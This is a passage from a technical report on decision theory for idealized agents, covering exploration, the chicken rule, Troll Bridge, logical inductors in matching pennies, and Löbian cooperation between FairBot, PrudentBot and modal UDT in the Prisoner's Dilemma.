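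Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent that uses it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to learn how the others play. Leike and colleagues show that if all players use this method, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of a best reply approaches 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs of their multi-agent results.

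In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, return to the case where players know the game. They acknowledge that the 2016 work did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, supply the missing proof, and extend the oracles to any finite number of actions. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing H about half the time, without needing exploration or a built-in coin.

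This seems to conflict with an impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. Foster and Young add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Exact equality then has probability zero, so the players do not randomise, and they cannot both learn to predict each other and act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs by filling in the missing probabilities of programs that may never halt, and it can fill them in so that both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the oracle.

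This approach depends on all the players having the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is unnecessary in one-shot matching pennies, because every reflective oracle gives the two players in the table the same even odds. But in the game where both players want their moves to agree, one player's oracle might select H and the other's T. Each player would then confidently expect the other to match its move, and both would get 0.

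## Adding exploration to the agent's choice

Reflective oracles work only if all the players consult the same one, but a programmer can add exploration to a single agent. An agent explores if it takes each action with some small probability, whatever payoff it expects. The question "what would happen if I played T?" then never has a false premise, because the agent might play T.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use probabilities to explain why an agent needs to explore. An agent that is certain that it will play H assigns T probability 0. To find its chance of winning given T, it must divide the probability of playing T and winning by the probability of playing T, but both are 0, so the result is undefined. If the agent explores with probability ε and tosses a fair coin whenever it explores, then T has probability at least ε/2 and the quotient is defined.

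Doubt about one's own action would also make the division possible, but the answer may be bad. In one of their examples, an agent is confident that it takes the left path, but a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. The agent expects that if it does go right, it is probably malfunctioning and many other things will go wrong as a result. So it avoids the right path for a reason that has nothing to do with the path. An agent that explores sometimes goes right while working properly, so it can find out where the path leads.

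Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory runs as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

The chicken rule also keeps the premise from being provably false, but it does so by a threat that the agent never has to carry out, and it needs no coin. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, connects the two ideas through a series of rules:

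- Take an action if you can prove that you will not take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The third rule needs no outside source of randomness. Whenever the agent becomes too sure of what it will do, it does something else, so it cannot predict its own exploration.

The chicken rule guarantees only that the agent can reason consistently about each action. Exploration gives the agent actual experience of each action, but sometimes makes it take a bad one. Against a mismatcher that always plays H, modal UDT wins every time, while an agent that has learned to play H but still explores wins with probability 1 − ε/2, or 95% of the time at ε = 0.1.

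Exploration alone does not give matching pennies an equilibrium, as a new calculation shows. Suppose each player has a definite preferred move and, independently with probability 0.1, explores by picking one of the two moves with equal chances. Each then plays its preferred move with probability 0.95. If the preferred moves agree, the matcher wins with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and if they differ, it wins with probability 0.095. The player more likely to lose would still gain by changing its preferred move, though slightly less than it would without exploration.

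### Searching for a linear payoff

In a comment on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Gurkenglas proposed an agent that explores but still decides by proof. Garrabrant replied several times.

Gurkenglas begins with the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. The agent chooses the probability p of taking the 10, which must be strictly between 0 and 1. It assumes that its expected payoff is a linear function of p and searches for a proof of which function it is. The true function is 5 + 5p. The agent can make p as close to 0 or 1 as it likes, so there might be no best choice. Gurkenglas therefore lets it use an infinitesimal ε, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, to make sure that one exists.

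Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof that the payoff is 5 − 5p, which would mean taking the 10 pays nothing. It then chooses p = ε and expects 5 − 5ε. But it gets 5 + 5ε on average, because the 10 still pays 10 on the rare occasions when the agent takes it. The agent's behaviour refutes the spurious statement, so Löb's theorem cannot make the statement true.

Garrabrant replied that this is exploration and not just uncertainty, since the agent's doubt is justified only if it sometimes takes the worse action. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually do something irreversible, such as switching itself off. It could instead simulate worlds in which its random source came out differently and learn from those. But it would then have to assume that its environment doesn't simulate them too, because otherwise the environment could punish it in one world for what it did in another.

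Gurkenglas answered that events of infinitesimal probability never happen, and that the agent includes them only to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant compared this to an agent that has an infinite sequence of private random bits and explores only if every bit is 0. In his view, this gives the agent the kind of causal counterfactual that the agents with a reflective oracle use, which changes the agent's action and holds the rest of the world fixed.

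### Matching pennies against a predictor of probabilities

Garrabrant also objected to the assumption that the payoff is linear. In his example, the agent is the matcher, and the mismatcher is a predictor called Omega. Omega knows the agent's probability p of playing H but cannot predict the move itself. It plays H if p is below 1/2 and T otherwise.

If p is below 1/2, the agent wins when it plays H, which happens with probability p. Otherwise it wins when it plays T, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is therefore min(p, 1 − p). This rises linearly to 1/2 at p = 1/2 and then falls linearly, so an agent that assumes a single straight line will misjudge its payoff.

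The following calculation is new. The agent plays its preferred move, except that with probability ε it explores by choosing a move with a fair coin toss. It changes its preferred move whenever the other move does better in its exploratory runs.

| Preferred move | Probability of H | Omega plays | Exploratory H | Exploratory T | Agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 − ε/2 | T | loses | wins | ε/2 |
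| T | ε/2 | H | wins | loses | ε/2 |

Whichever move the agent prefers, its exploratory runs show that the other move is better. When it switches, Omega switches too, so the agent is no better off. It wins only when it explores and the coin lands on the move it does not prefer. At ε = 0.1, it wins 5% of the time, whereas it would win half the time by tossing a fair coin in every round.

The agent would not see the problem in its long-run records. If it prefers H in half the rounds and T in the other half, each move wins half of its exploratory runs. The agent concludes that each move is worth 1/2, but it earns 0.05. If it counted every run, deliberate as well as exploratory, it would get the correct figure of 0.05 for each move, but it still would not learn that mixing the two moves is better than choosing one.

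Gurkenglas replied that the list of actions should include the new options the agent gains from a random source that Omega cannot predict. The actions are then "play H with probability p" for every p from 0 to 1. The agent chooses a distribution over these actions, and its expected payoff is the average of min(p, 1 − p) under that distribution. This average is linear in the probabilities the agent assigns to the values of p, even though min(p, 1 − p) is not linear in p. The agent does best by putting all but an infinitesimal part of its probability on p = 1/2, and so earns 1/2.

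Garrabrant agreed that this is the right way to think about the game, but objected that the agent had assumed linearity without observing it. He wrote that with private randomness, the payoff is linear in what the agent does with the random result, but not in the probability it chooses. The agent needs some way to find out whether Omega responds to that probability or to what the agent does with the result.

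A further new calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the agent explores by drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1.

- **Omega sees the p that the agent drew.** Each p then earns min(p, 1 − p) in exploratory runs as well as deliberate ones. The agent learns that 1/2 is best, and at ε = 0.1 it wins 47.5% of the time, since a p drawn at random wins only a quarter of the time on average.
- **Omega sees only the overall probability of H.** If the agent prefers p = 1/2, the overall probability is also 1/2, so Omega plays T. An exploratory p = 0 then wins every time, and the agent switches to it. The overall probability falls to ε/2 and Omega plays H, after which p = 1 looks best. The agent keeps switching between 0 and 1 and again wins ε/2 of the time.

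Adding the mixed strategies to the list therefore solves the problem only if exploration changes what Omega predicts. Someone who knows the game can write it down in the right form for the agent, but an agent that has to learn the form from its exploratory runs can get it wrong, and more exploration of the same kind will not correct the error.

### Twins with the same source code

The discussion then turned to what it means to prove that the payoff is a particular linear function of p. Suppose an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 dollars proves that p = 1/2 and that its payoff is 7.5. Garrabrant noted that many straight lines pass through that point, so the agent still does not know what payoff another p would give. Gurkenglas replied that the agent never proves with certainty which p it chooses, because it always keeps some chance of exploring. In practice, exploration would depend on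 a bit in the agent's code that is always set to "do not explore", but the agent would reason as if the bit could flip.

Garrabrant answered with a case in which an agent and its twin, which have the same source code, each choose between 5 and 10 dollars. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Garrabrant assumes that an agent that proves two different payoff functions takes the 5 dollars.

1. The agent can prove that it and its twin do the same thing, so its payoff is 5 + 5p.
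2. Suppose it is also provable that both take the 5. The agent ignores the part about itself, because it always keeps a chance of exploring, but accepts the part about its twin.
3. If the twin takes the 5, the agent gets 5 for taking the 5 and nothing for taking the 10, so its payoff is 5 − 5p.
4. The agent now has two different functions, so it takes the 5. The twin has the same code and does so too.

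So if it is provable that both agents take the 5, they both take the 5. By Löb's theorem, this is provable, so each gets 5 when both could have had 10. The rule that protects the agent from proofs about itself does not apply to the same proof about its twin.

Garrabrant considered two repairs. In the first, an agent that finds two payoff functions takes an action on which they disagree, which refutes one of them. This is close to the chicken rule, and an agent that uses that rule hardly needs the rest of the proposal. In the second, the agent's proof system cannot prove what the agent does. This is hard to arrange, because a system that leaves out only the statement "I take 5" might still prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would do just as much harm.

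In his last reply, Gurkenglas said that the twins cannot prove that they act alike, because each has its own exploration bit. They act alike with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². When both mean to take the 10, the expected payoff is (1 − ε)²·10 + ε²·5, which is infinitesimally close to 10.

This reply works if the bits are truly random and independent. If they are constants in the code, PA can prove that they never flip, and the proof about the twin succeeds again. For the reply to still work, the agent would have to ignore a fact about its twin that anyone can check by reading the code. Infinitesimal exploration therefore requires an agent that decides by proof to have either truly random bits or a restriction on what it may prove.

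### Exploring and acting on purpose

The agent that plays against Omega goes wrong because Omega replies differently to exploratory moves and deliberate ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem with an agent that explores and is interviewing for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and may overlook a theft that is only a rare experiment, so when the agent explores by stealing, the results may be good. If the agent concluded that it should steal as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

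*Predictable Exploration* considers a remedy in which the agent explores in a way that others can foresee, so that it learns what happens when it takes an action reliably. But if the agent can also foresee its own exploration, it again has to ask about actions that it knows it will not take.

In matching pennies, predictable exploration would at least give the agent true information. If Omega could foresee every exploratory move, the agent would learn that H and T both always lose. If the agent instead explored different values of p and let Omega see each one, it would learn that p = 1/2 wins half the time. The agent therefore needs to reveal p but keep the result of each toss private.

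### Odd counterfactuals under the chicken rule

The problems with exploration matter more because the chicken rule does not always give sensible answers. Fallenstein's example is a variant of the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. Taking the 5 always pays 5. Taking the 10 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, when it pays 0. An agent that simply takes the 10 gets 10, because PA is sound and so does not prove that the agent doesn't take it.

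The table shows a new calculation for two versions of modal UDT, whose search order acts much like a chicken rule. One version uses proofs in PA and the other in PA+1. Both look for the highest payoff first and, for each payoff, consider the 10 before the 5.

| World | Modal UDT with PA | Payoff | Modal UDT with PA+1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | takes the 10 | 0 | takes the 10 | 0 |
| w1 | takes the 5 | 5 | takes the 10 | 10 |
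| w2 and later | takes the 5 | 5 | takes the 10 | 10 |

The version with PA takes the 10 only at w0. Every statement counts as provable at w0, including "the agent does not take the 10", so the 10 pays nothing. PA therefore proves "if I take the 10, I get 0", and the agent takes the 5. That conclusion is consistent with everything the agent can prove, but it is wrong about what the 10 would have paid.

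The version with PA+1 disregards w0 and gets 10, but a problem that refers to proofs in PA+1 would defeat it in the same way. Exploration with a real coin works better. If the agent sometimes takes the 10 at random, PA cannot prove that it doesn't, so the agent gets 10 when it explores this way and learns to take the 10.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem that defeats exploration as well. An agent can cross a bridge, which pays 10, or stay off it, which pays 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. Modal UDT goes through the same steps here as in the last table, with crossing in place of taking the 10. Modal UDT with PA crosses only at w0, where PA counts as inconsistent, so it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

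It is reasonable for an agent that relies only on proofs not to cross, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent. One would expect an agent that weighs risks to do better. The next version has an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, which is its chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross. The agent can reason as follows:

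- Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose that I cross.
- My expected payoff from crossing is then −10, which is less than 0, so I did not cross for the payoff.
- The chicken rule must have made me cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.

So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields −10, and it never crosses. This holds however small the loss from the explosion is, so the agent would give up the 10 points for a safe crossing even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

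In the version for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses either to explore or because of the chicken rule. Almost the same proof applies. An agent that learns from experience without using logic might still cross, because if it expects crossing to be good from the start, it will cross on purpose and get 10 each time. But an agent that accepts proofs will come to reject crossing, whatever it expected at first.

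One reader replied that the agent's reasoning can seem sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, so it has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski granted that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared it to choosing a chess move. A player may reject a good move without considering its consequences because they assume that only a mad person would choose it, and so expect to play the rest of the game badly after making it.

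*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge unfair, because most methods for learning by trial have some feature that makes them try uncertain actions, and one can design a troll to punish that feature. The post compares exploration to a randomised controlled trial, which also could not reveal an action's effects if the world reacted to the randomising. This is a good reason not to demand that an agent succeed on Troll Bridge, but it does not answer Demski's complaint that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should only be unsure. For matching pennies, the unfairness is relevant only if the opponent can tell exploratory moves from deliberate ones, and an ordinary mismatcher responds only to the move itself.

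*Musings on Exploration* raises a different objection to exploring, which is that some actions are disastrous even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. It argues that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove forced exploration. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that understood what exploration was for would keep it. No move is disastrous in a single round of matching pennies, so the objection is weak there.

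### Agents that estimate with a logical inductor

Much of this work on exploration concerns agents that estimate their payoffs with a logical inductor, a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. The probabilities are like prices in a market where traders buy and sell bets on the statements. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict some late digit of π, the inductor gives each possible value a probability of about 1/10 until it has computed the digit. Its probability for each statement converges as it runs.

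An agent can use the inductor to estimate its expected payoff for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. But Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that such an agent may never learn to take 10 dollars instead of 5. The market cannot correct a false estimate for an action that the agent never takes. A trader can bet that the 10 pays badly, with the bet called off unless the agent takes the 10. If the agent always takes the 5, every such bet is called off and the trader never loses money.

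The usual solution is the third rule in the series above, under which the agent takes any action it is nearly certain it won't take. *Musings on Exploration* notes that the problem affects rare actions as well as those with probability 0, because dividing by a small probability magnifies small errors in the underlying probabilities. The agent has to make real mistakes to get accurate estimates. A commenter on *What would I do?* says that people, by contrast, can often judge an action without trying it because they assume that the world follows simple rules.

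A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, which suggests that this obstacle comes from approximating proof search rather than from proof search itself. This is true in the 5-and-10 problem, but in matching pennies modal UDT takes its default action, while an agent with an inductor can still act on probabilities.

### Two inductors play matching pennies

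*Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda* argues that when such agents play a game repeatedly, their long-run frequencies of play approach a correlated equilibrium if their inductors are of similar strength. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may depend on each other, but no player who knows only their own move can gain by changing it.

The argument depends on calibration. If an inductor gives statements of one kind a probability of 70% in many rounds, about 70% of them are true. In matching pennies, this leads to even odds, by a derivation that is new to this report. Exploration becomes rare enough over time to ignore.

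The matcher plays H only when it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the mismatcher playing H. Because its probabilities are calibrated, the mismatcher plays H in at least half of these rounds, so (H,H) is at least as frequent as (H,T). The mismatcher plays T only when it assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the matcher playing H, so (H,T) is at least as frequent as (T,T). Likewise, (T,T) is at least as frequent as (T,H), and (T,H) is at least as frequent as (H,H). These conditions can all hold only if the four frequencies are equal, so each pair of moves occurs a quarter of the time and each player wins half the rounds.

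Neither player needs a source of randomness. Each is a deterministic program whose moves look random to its opponent because the opponent cannot compute them in time. If the matcher began to favour H in a pattern the mismatcher could detect, the mismatcher would respond with T, and the matcher would learn to stop favouring H.

The argument assumes that a player's own move tells it nothing about its opponent's. One commenter asked for a proof that this assumption ever holds in an interesting case, such as a game between identical players. The assumption fails when one player is much stronger. In the post's example, a weak inductor plays the mismatcher against a strong one that can compute all of its moves except the exploratory ones. The weak player gets a very small payoff if both play H and nothing if both play T. It can surprise its opponent only when it explores, which it does ever more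 rarely, so it ends up almost always playing H for the small payoff. It could have won about half the time by flipping a private coin.

Like a pseudo-random generator, an inductor thus protects its user only against opponents that cannot outcompute it, so it does not protect against proof-searching agents with unlimited computing power.

Even so, inductors appealed to researchers who had worked with modal agents. They run on ordinary computers, though very slowly, and they can represent the belief that an opponent is equally likely to play H or T. They may also avoid some of the trouble that Löb's theorem causes. In the discussion under *Musings on Exploration*, one participant relayed an observation that the theorem no longer holds if "provable" is replaced by "has probability at least 95%". Inductors do not avoid all of the trouble, since *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof,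 that an exploring agent with an inductor can cross the bridge safely for a long time and then stop for good when it discovers the argument from Löb's theorem.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks when an agent will keep its way of deciding instead of replacing it. This question is also at issue in the dispute over whether an agent would remove its own exploration. Earlier work on it used agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory.

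## Cooperation by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and why it is fragile

Giving a proof-based agent a private coin or a reflective oracle can let it do well in matching pennies, but might stop it from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation there depends on what the players can prove about each other, and small changes to an agent can prevent those proofs.

Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate (C) and 1 if both defect (D). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. As Barasz and colleagues recount, Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should still cooperate, because they are alike and so will make the same choice, and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning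 superrationality. Proof-based agents don't have to assume that they are alike, because each can read the other's code and check what follows from it.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rules. The two programs may be written differently. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

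1. PA can read the rules off the code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If A ∧ B is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by step 1 both are true. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate. Slepnev was the first to prove the result, in an unpublished draft. On the chain of worlds, both cooperate at w0 because every boxed statement is true there. At each later world, each cooperates because the other has cooperated at all earlier worlds.

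The result depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. If two agents instead cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent defects, they always defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves exchanged. This happens even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

Cooperation between FairBots is otherwise robust. They can use different programming languages and even different formal theories, provided that both theories can prove everything in some common theory that is strong enough for the argument. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 would cooperate with one that searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. A similar argument works for FairBots with limited resources, using the bounded version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016) proves.

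### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is equivalent to CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the person should spread it in return.

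Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The table shows the results against four opponents, with the move of the agent on the left given first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
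| **FairBot** | (C,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| **PrudentBot** | (D,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) |

The second condition needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its proof search fails. On the chain, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at w0 and defects from w1 on. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects, but PA+1 can, because its extra axiom is false at w0. PrudentBot follows the same pattern against DefectBot. So when PrudentBot plays FairBot or a copy of itself, the second condition holds at every world. The first condition then leads to cooperation, as it does for two FairBots. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against its own copy. A theory stronger than PA+1 would let it cooperate with more opponents at no risk.

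When players submit programs, any two unexploitable agents that cooperate with each other form a Nash equilibrium. A player could get more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 only by defecting against a cooperator, and an unexploitable agent never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. LaVictoire and colleagues stress that their agents can reach such an equilibrium without the near-identical programs that earlier constructions required.

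PrudentBot has to use a test agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent of rank 0 that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent considers only what is provable about its opponent's move against it. If it cooperates with FairBot at every world, FairBot also cooperates with it at every world, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

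PrudentBot is not the best reply to every modal agent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues do not expect agents like TrollBot to arise naturally. They also decline to conclude that intelligent agents in general will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

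### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating proofs

Löb's theorem can't be used to prove a player's move in matching pennies. Suppose each player makes the winning reply whenever it can prove the other's move, and let h be the statement that the matcher plays H. If PA proved h, the mismatcher would find the proof and play T. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA would also prove that the mismatcher plays T. The matcher would find that proof and play T as well, making h false.

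So PA proves □h → ¬h. A proof of h would make h false, so a sound theory cannot prove h. Likewise, a proof that the matcher plays T would make that statement false. For two FairBots, let c be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of c would make c true, so PA proves □c → c, and by Löb's theorem it also proves c. The statement c therefore behaves like Henkin's sentence, whereas h behaves like Gödel's.

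The Prisoner's Dilemma also contains a conflict of interest, since each player gains by defecting against a cooperator. FairBot's rule gives up that gain, and an opponent that tries to take it does badly. A new calculation illustrates this with an opponent that defects if it can prove that FairBot cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. At w0 FairBot cooperates and the opponent defects. At w1 both defect. From w2 on, the opponent can no longer prove that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates while FairBot defects, and it gets 0.

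Differences in consistency assumptions are also easier to resolve when both players want to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot, which defects at every world up to w<sub>K</sub> and then cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every world from w<sub>K</sub> on. The early defections make an ordinary FairBot defect permanently. But a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) disregards those worlds, and a new calculation on the chain shows that it and WaitFairBot cooperate. For any fixed modal agent that defects against DefectBot, some larger K still prevents cooperation. Choosing a larger number than the opponent's programmer helps the programmer of the frozen counter-agent in matching pennies, but WaitFairBot's programmer gains nothing by it and may lose the other player's cooperation.

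### Modal UDT against a copy of itself

FairBot and PrudentBot have cooperation written into their rules. Modal UDT only tries to get the best outcome it can prove, so it is a harder test of whether proofs lead to cooperation. The modal UDT calculations below are new.

In this game, modal UDT checks the payoffs in the order 3, 2, 1, 0. In the first case, two identical copies play each other, and each considers C before D for every payoff.

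| World | Conclusion both players act on | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C pays 3 | (C,C) | 2, 2 |
| w1 | D pays 3 | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| w2 and later | C pays 2 | (C,C) | 2, 2 |

At w0 both copies cooperate because they falsely conclude that cooperating yields 3. It yields only 2, so at w1 they try defecting, which they can still "prove" yields 3. That also fails to yield 3, so at w2 they return to cooperating, which yielded 2 the only time they tried it. No new pair of moves occurs after that, so the conclusion remains provable and they keep cooperating. If both copies consider D first, they defect at w0 and cooperate at w1, then keep cooperating from w2 on. PA proves that they act alike, but proving that they cooperate requires PA+2.

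Now suppose that player 1 considers C first and player 2 considers D first, with everything else the same.

| World | Player 1's conclusion | Player 2's conclusion | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C pays 3 | D pays 3 | (C,D) | 0, 3 |
| w1 | D pays 3 | D pays 3 | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| w2 | D pays 1 | C pays 3 | (D,C) | 3, 0 |
| w3 | C pays 0 | C pays 0 | (C,C) | 2, 2 |
| w4 and later | none | none | defaults | |

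At w2 player 1 has received 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the best it can prove is that defecting yields 1. Player 2 has not yet cooperated at any world, so it has not refuted the conclusion that cooperating yields 3. By w4 each player has received two different payoffs for each action, and neither can prove anything useful. Each then takes its default action, as in matching pennies. If the default is the first action on each player's list, player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects, and player 1 gets 0.

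Cooperation can also fail when the players use different theories. If both players consider C first, but player 1 uses PA and player 2 uses PA+1, the moves from w0 to w3 are (C,C), (D,C), (D,D) and (C,D). At w4 player 1 falls back on its default. Player 2 disregards w0 and can still prove that cooperating yields 0, so it cooperates. If player 1's default is D, this conclusion is never refuted, and player 2 keeps cooperating while player 1 defects. Two FairBots with these theories would have cooperated.

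Modal UDT does not cooperate with FairBot either.

| World | Modal UDT's conclusion | Modal UDT | FairBot | Modal UDT's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C pays 3 | C | C | 2 |
| w1 | D pays 3 | D | C | 3 |
| w2 | D pays 3 | D | D | 1 |
| w3 | C pays 2 | C | D | 0 |
| w4 and later | none | default | D | 0 or 1 |

FairBot cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates at every world, but modal UDT defects at w1 to check whether defecting gives a higher payoff. Using a stronger theory only delays the defection. If modal UDT considers D first, it can eventually prove only that cooperating gives a payoff of 0, so it cooperates and gets 0 whatever its default is.

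### Unequal payoffs and unequal searches

Slepnev warned that two agents built on an early version of his design, which limited proof length, would fail to cooperate if their payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma differed even slightly. It is easy to prove that identical programs in identical positions return the same move. When the positions differ, an agent has to work out what the other will choose. To prove that the other will cooperate, it must also prove that the other will not find a proof of some better option first. That requires proving that their proof system is consistent, which the system cannot do for itself.

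Modal UDT uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so a small difference in payoffs does no harm. If one player gets 2.1 for mutual cooperation and the other gets 2, the chain is the same as before. But a change in one player's ranking matters, even if it makes that player more inclined to cooperate. Suppose player 2 prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator, and both players consider C first. The moves become (C,C), (D,C), (D,D) and (C,D), and both players again reach their defaults at w4. The players no longer act alike because player 1 has a reason to leave C at w1 and player 2 does not.

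Slepnev's later agent with a chicken rule can also tolerate slightly unequal payoffs. Suppose the agent is a formula of arithmetic that applies the rule to C and then to D. When the rule is not triggered, the agent takes C if PA proves that C yields a higher payoff than D, and D otherwise.

The rule makes two of these agents both cooperate at w0 and both defect at w1. PA can therefore prove that cooperating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1, so both cooperate from w2 on. If the labels C and D are swapped in the game, PA no longer proves that C has the higher payoff, so the agents take D and still get the better outcome. The argument assumes that PA+1 is consistent, which first holds at w2.

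However, as in matching pennies, the order in which an agent applies the chicken rule to its moves matters. If one agent applies the rule to D before C, the moves at w0 and w1 are (C,D) and (D,C). Each agent then concludes that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect from w2 on. For these agents and for modal UDT, an arbitrary detail of the search can do more damage than a small difference in what the players want.

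### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem guarantees that FairBots cooperate, but it does not make their reasoning easy to imagine. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch uses a shorter argument, based on a lemma by James Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes x to be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. He calls the group trustworthy if a proof that everyone cooperates would be enough to ensure that they do, written □x → x. The lemma then states that if a group cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. The proof has six lines:

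1. PA proves x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves □x → x.
5. So PA proves □(□x → x).
6. From lines 3 and 5, PA proves x.

The proof uses only two properties of the box: whatever PA proves is provably provable, and if PA proves both an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, not only GL. This makes the lemma attractive for agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem can fail.

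Critch applies the lemma to a group whose members may use different extensions of PA. Each member cooperates if it can prove that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof of their cooperation that is valid in all the members' theories. The lemma implies that they all cooperate. Critch estimates that this argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

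Let A mean that Alice cooperates and B that Bob cooperates. In Payor's version of FairBot, Alice cooperates exactly when □(□A → B), that is, when she can prove that if her own cooperation is provable, then Bob cooperates. What Bob can prove about Alice depends on her choice, so Payor's idea is that she should assume he can prove she cooperates and check how he responds. This spares her from tracing an endless chain of their reasoning about each other's reasoning.

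One reader objected that □A → B is also true if Alice's cooperation is not provable, so Alice might cooperate because she had proved that no proof of her cooperation exists. False premises cause the same trouble in the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, where they lead to spurious proofs. Payor replied that Alice cannot cooperate for this reason, because PA never proves that a statement is unprovable. He suggested that two odd features of the formalism may be cancelling each other out.

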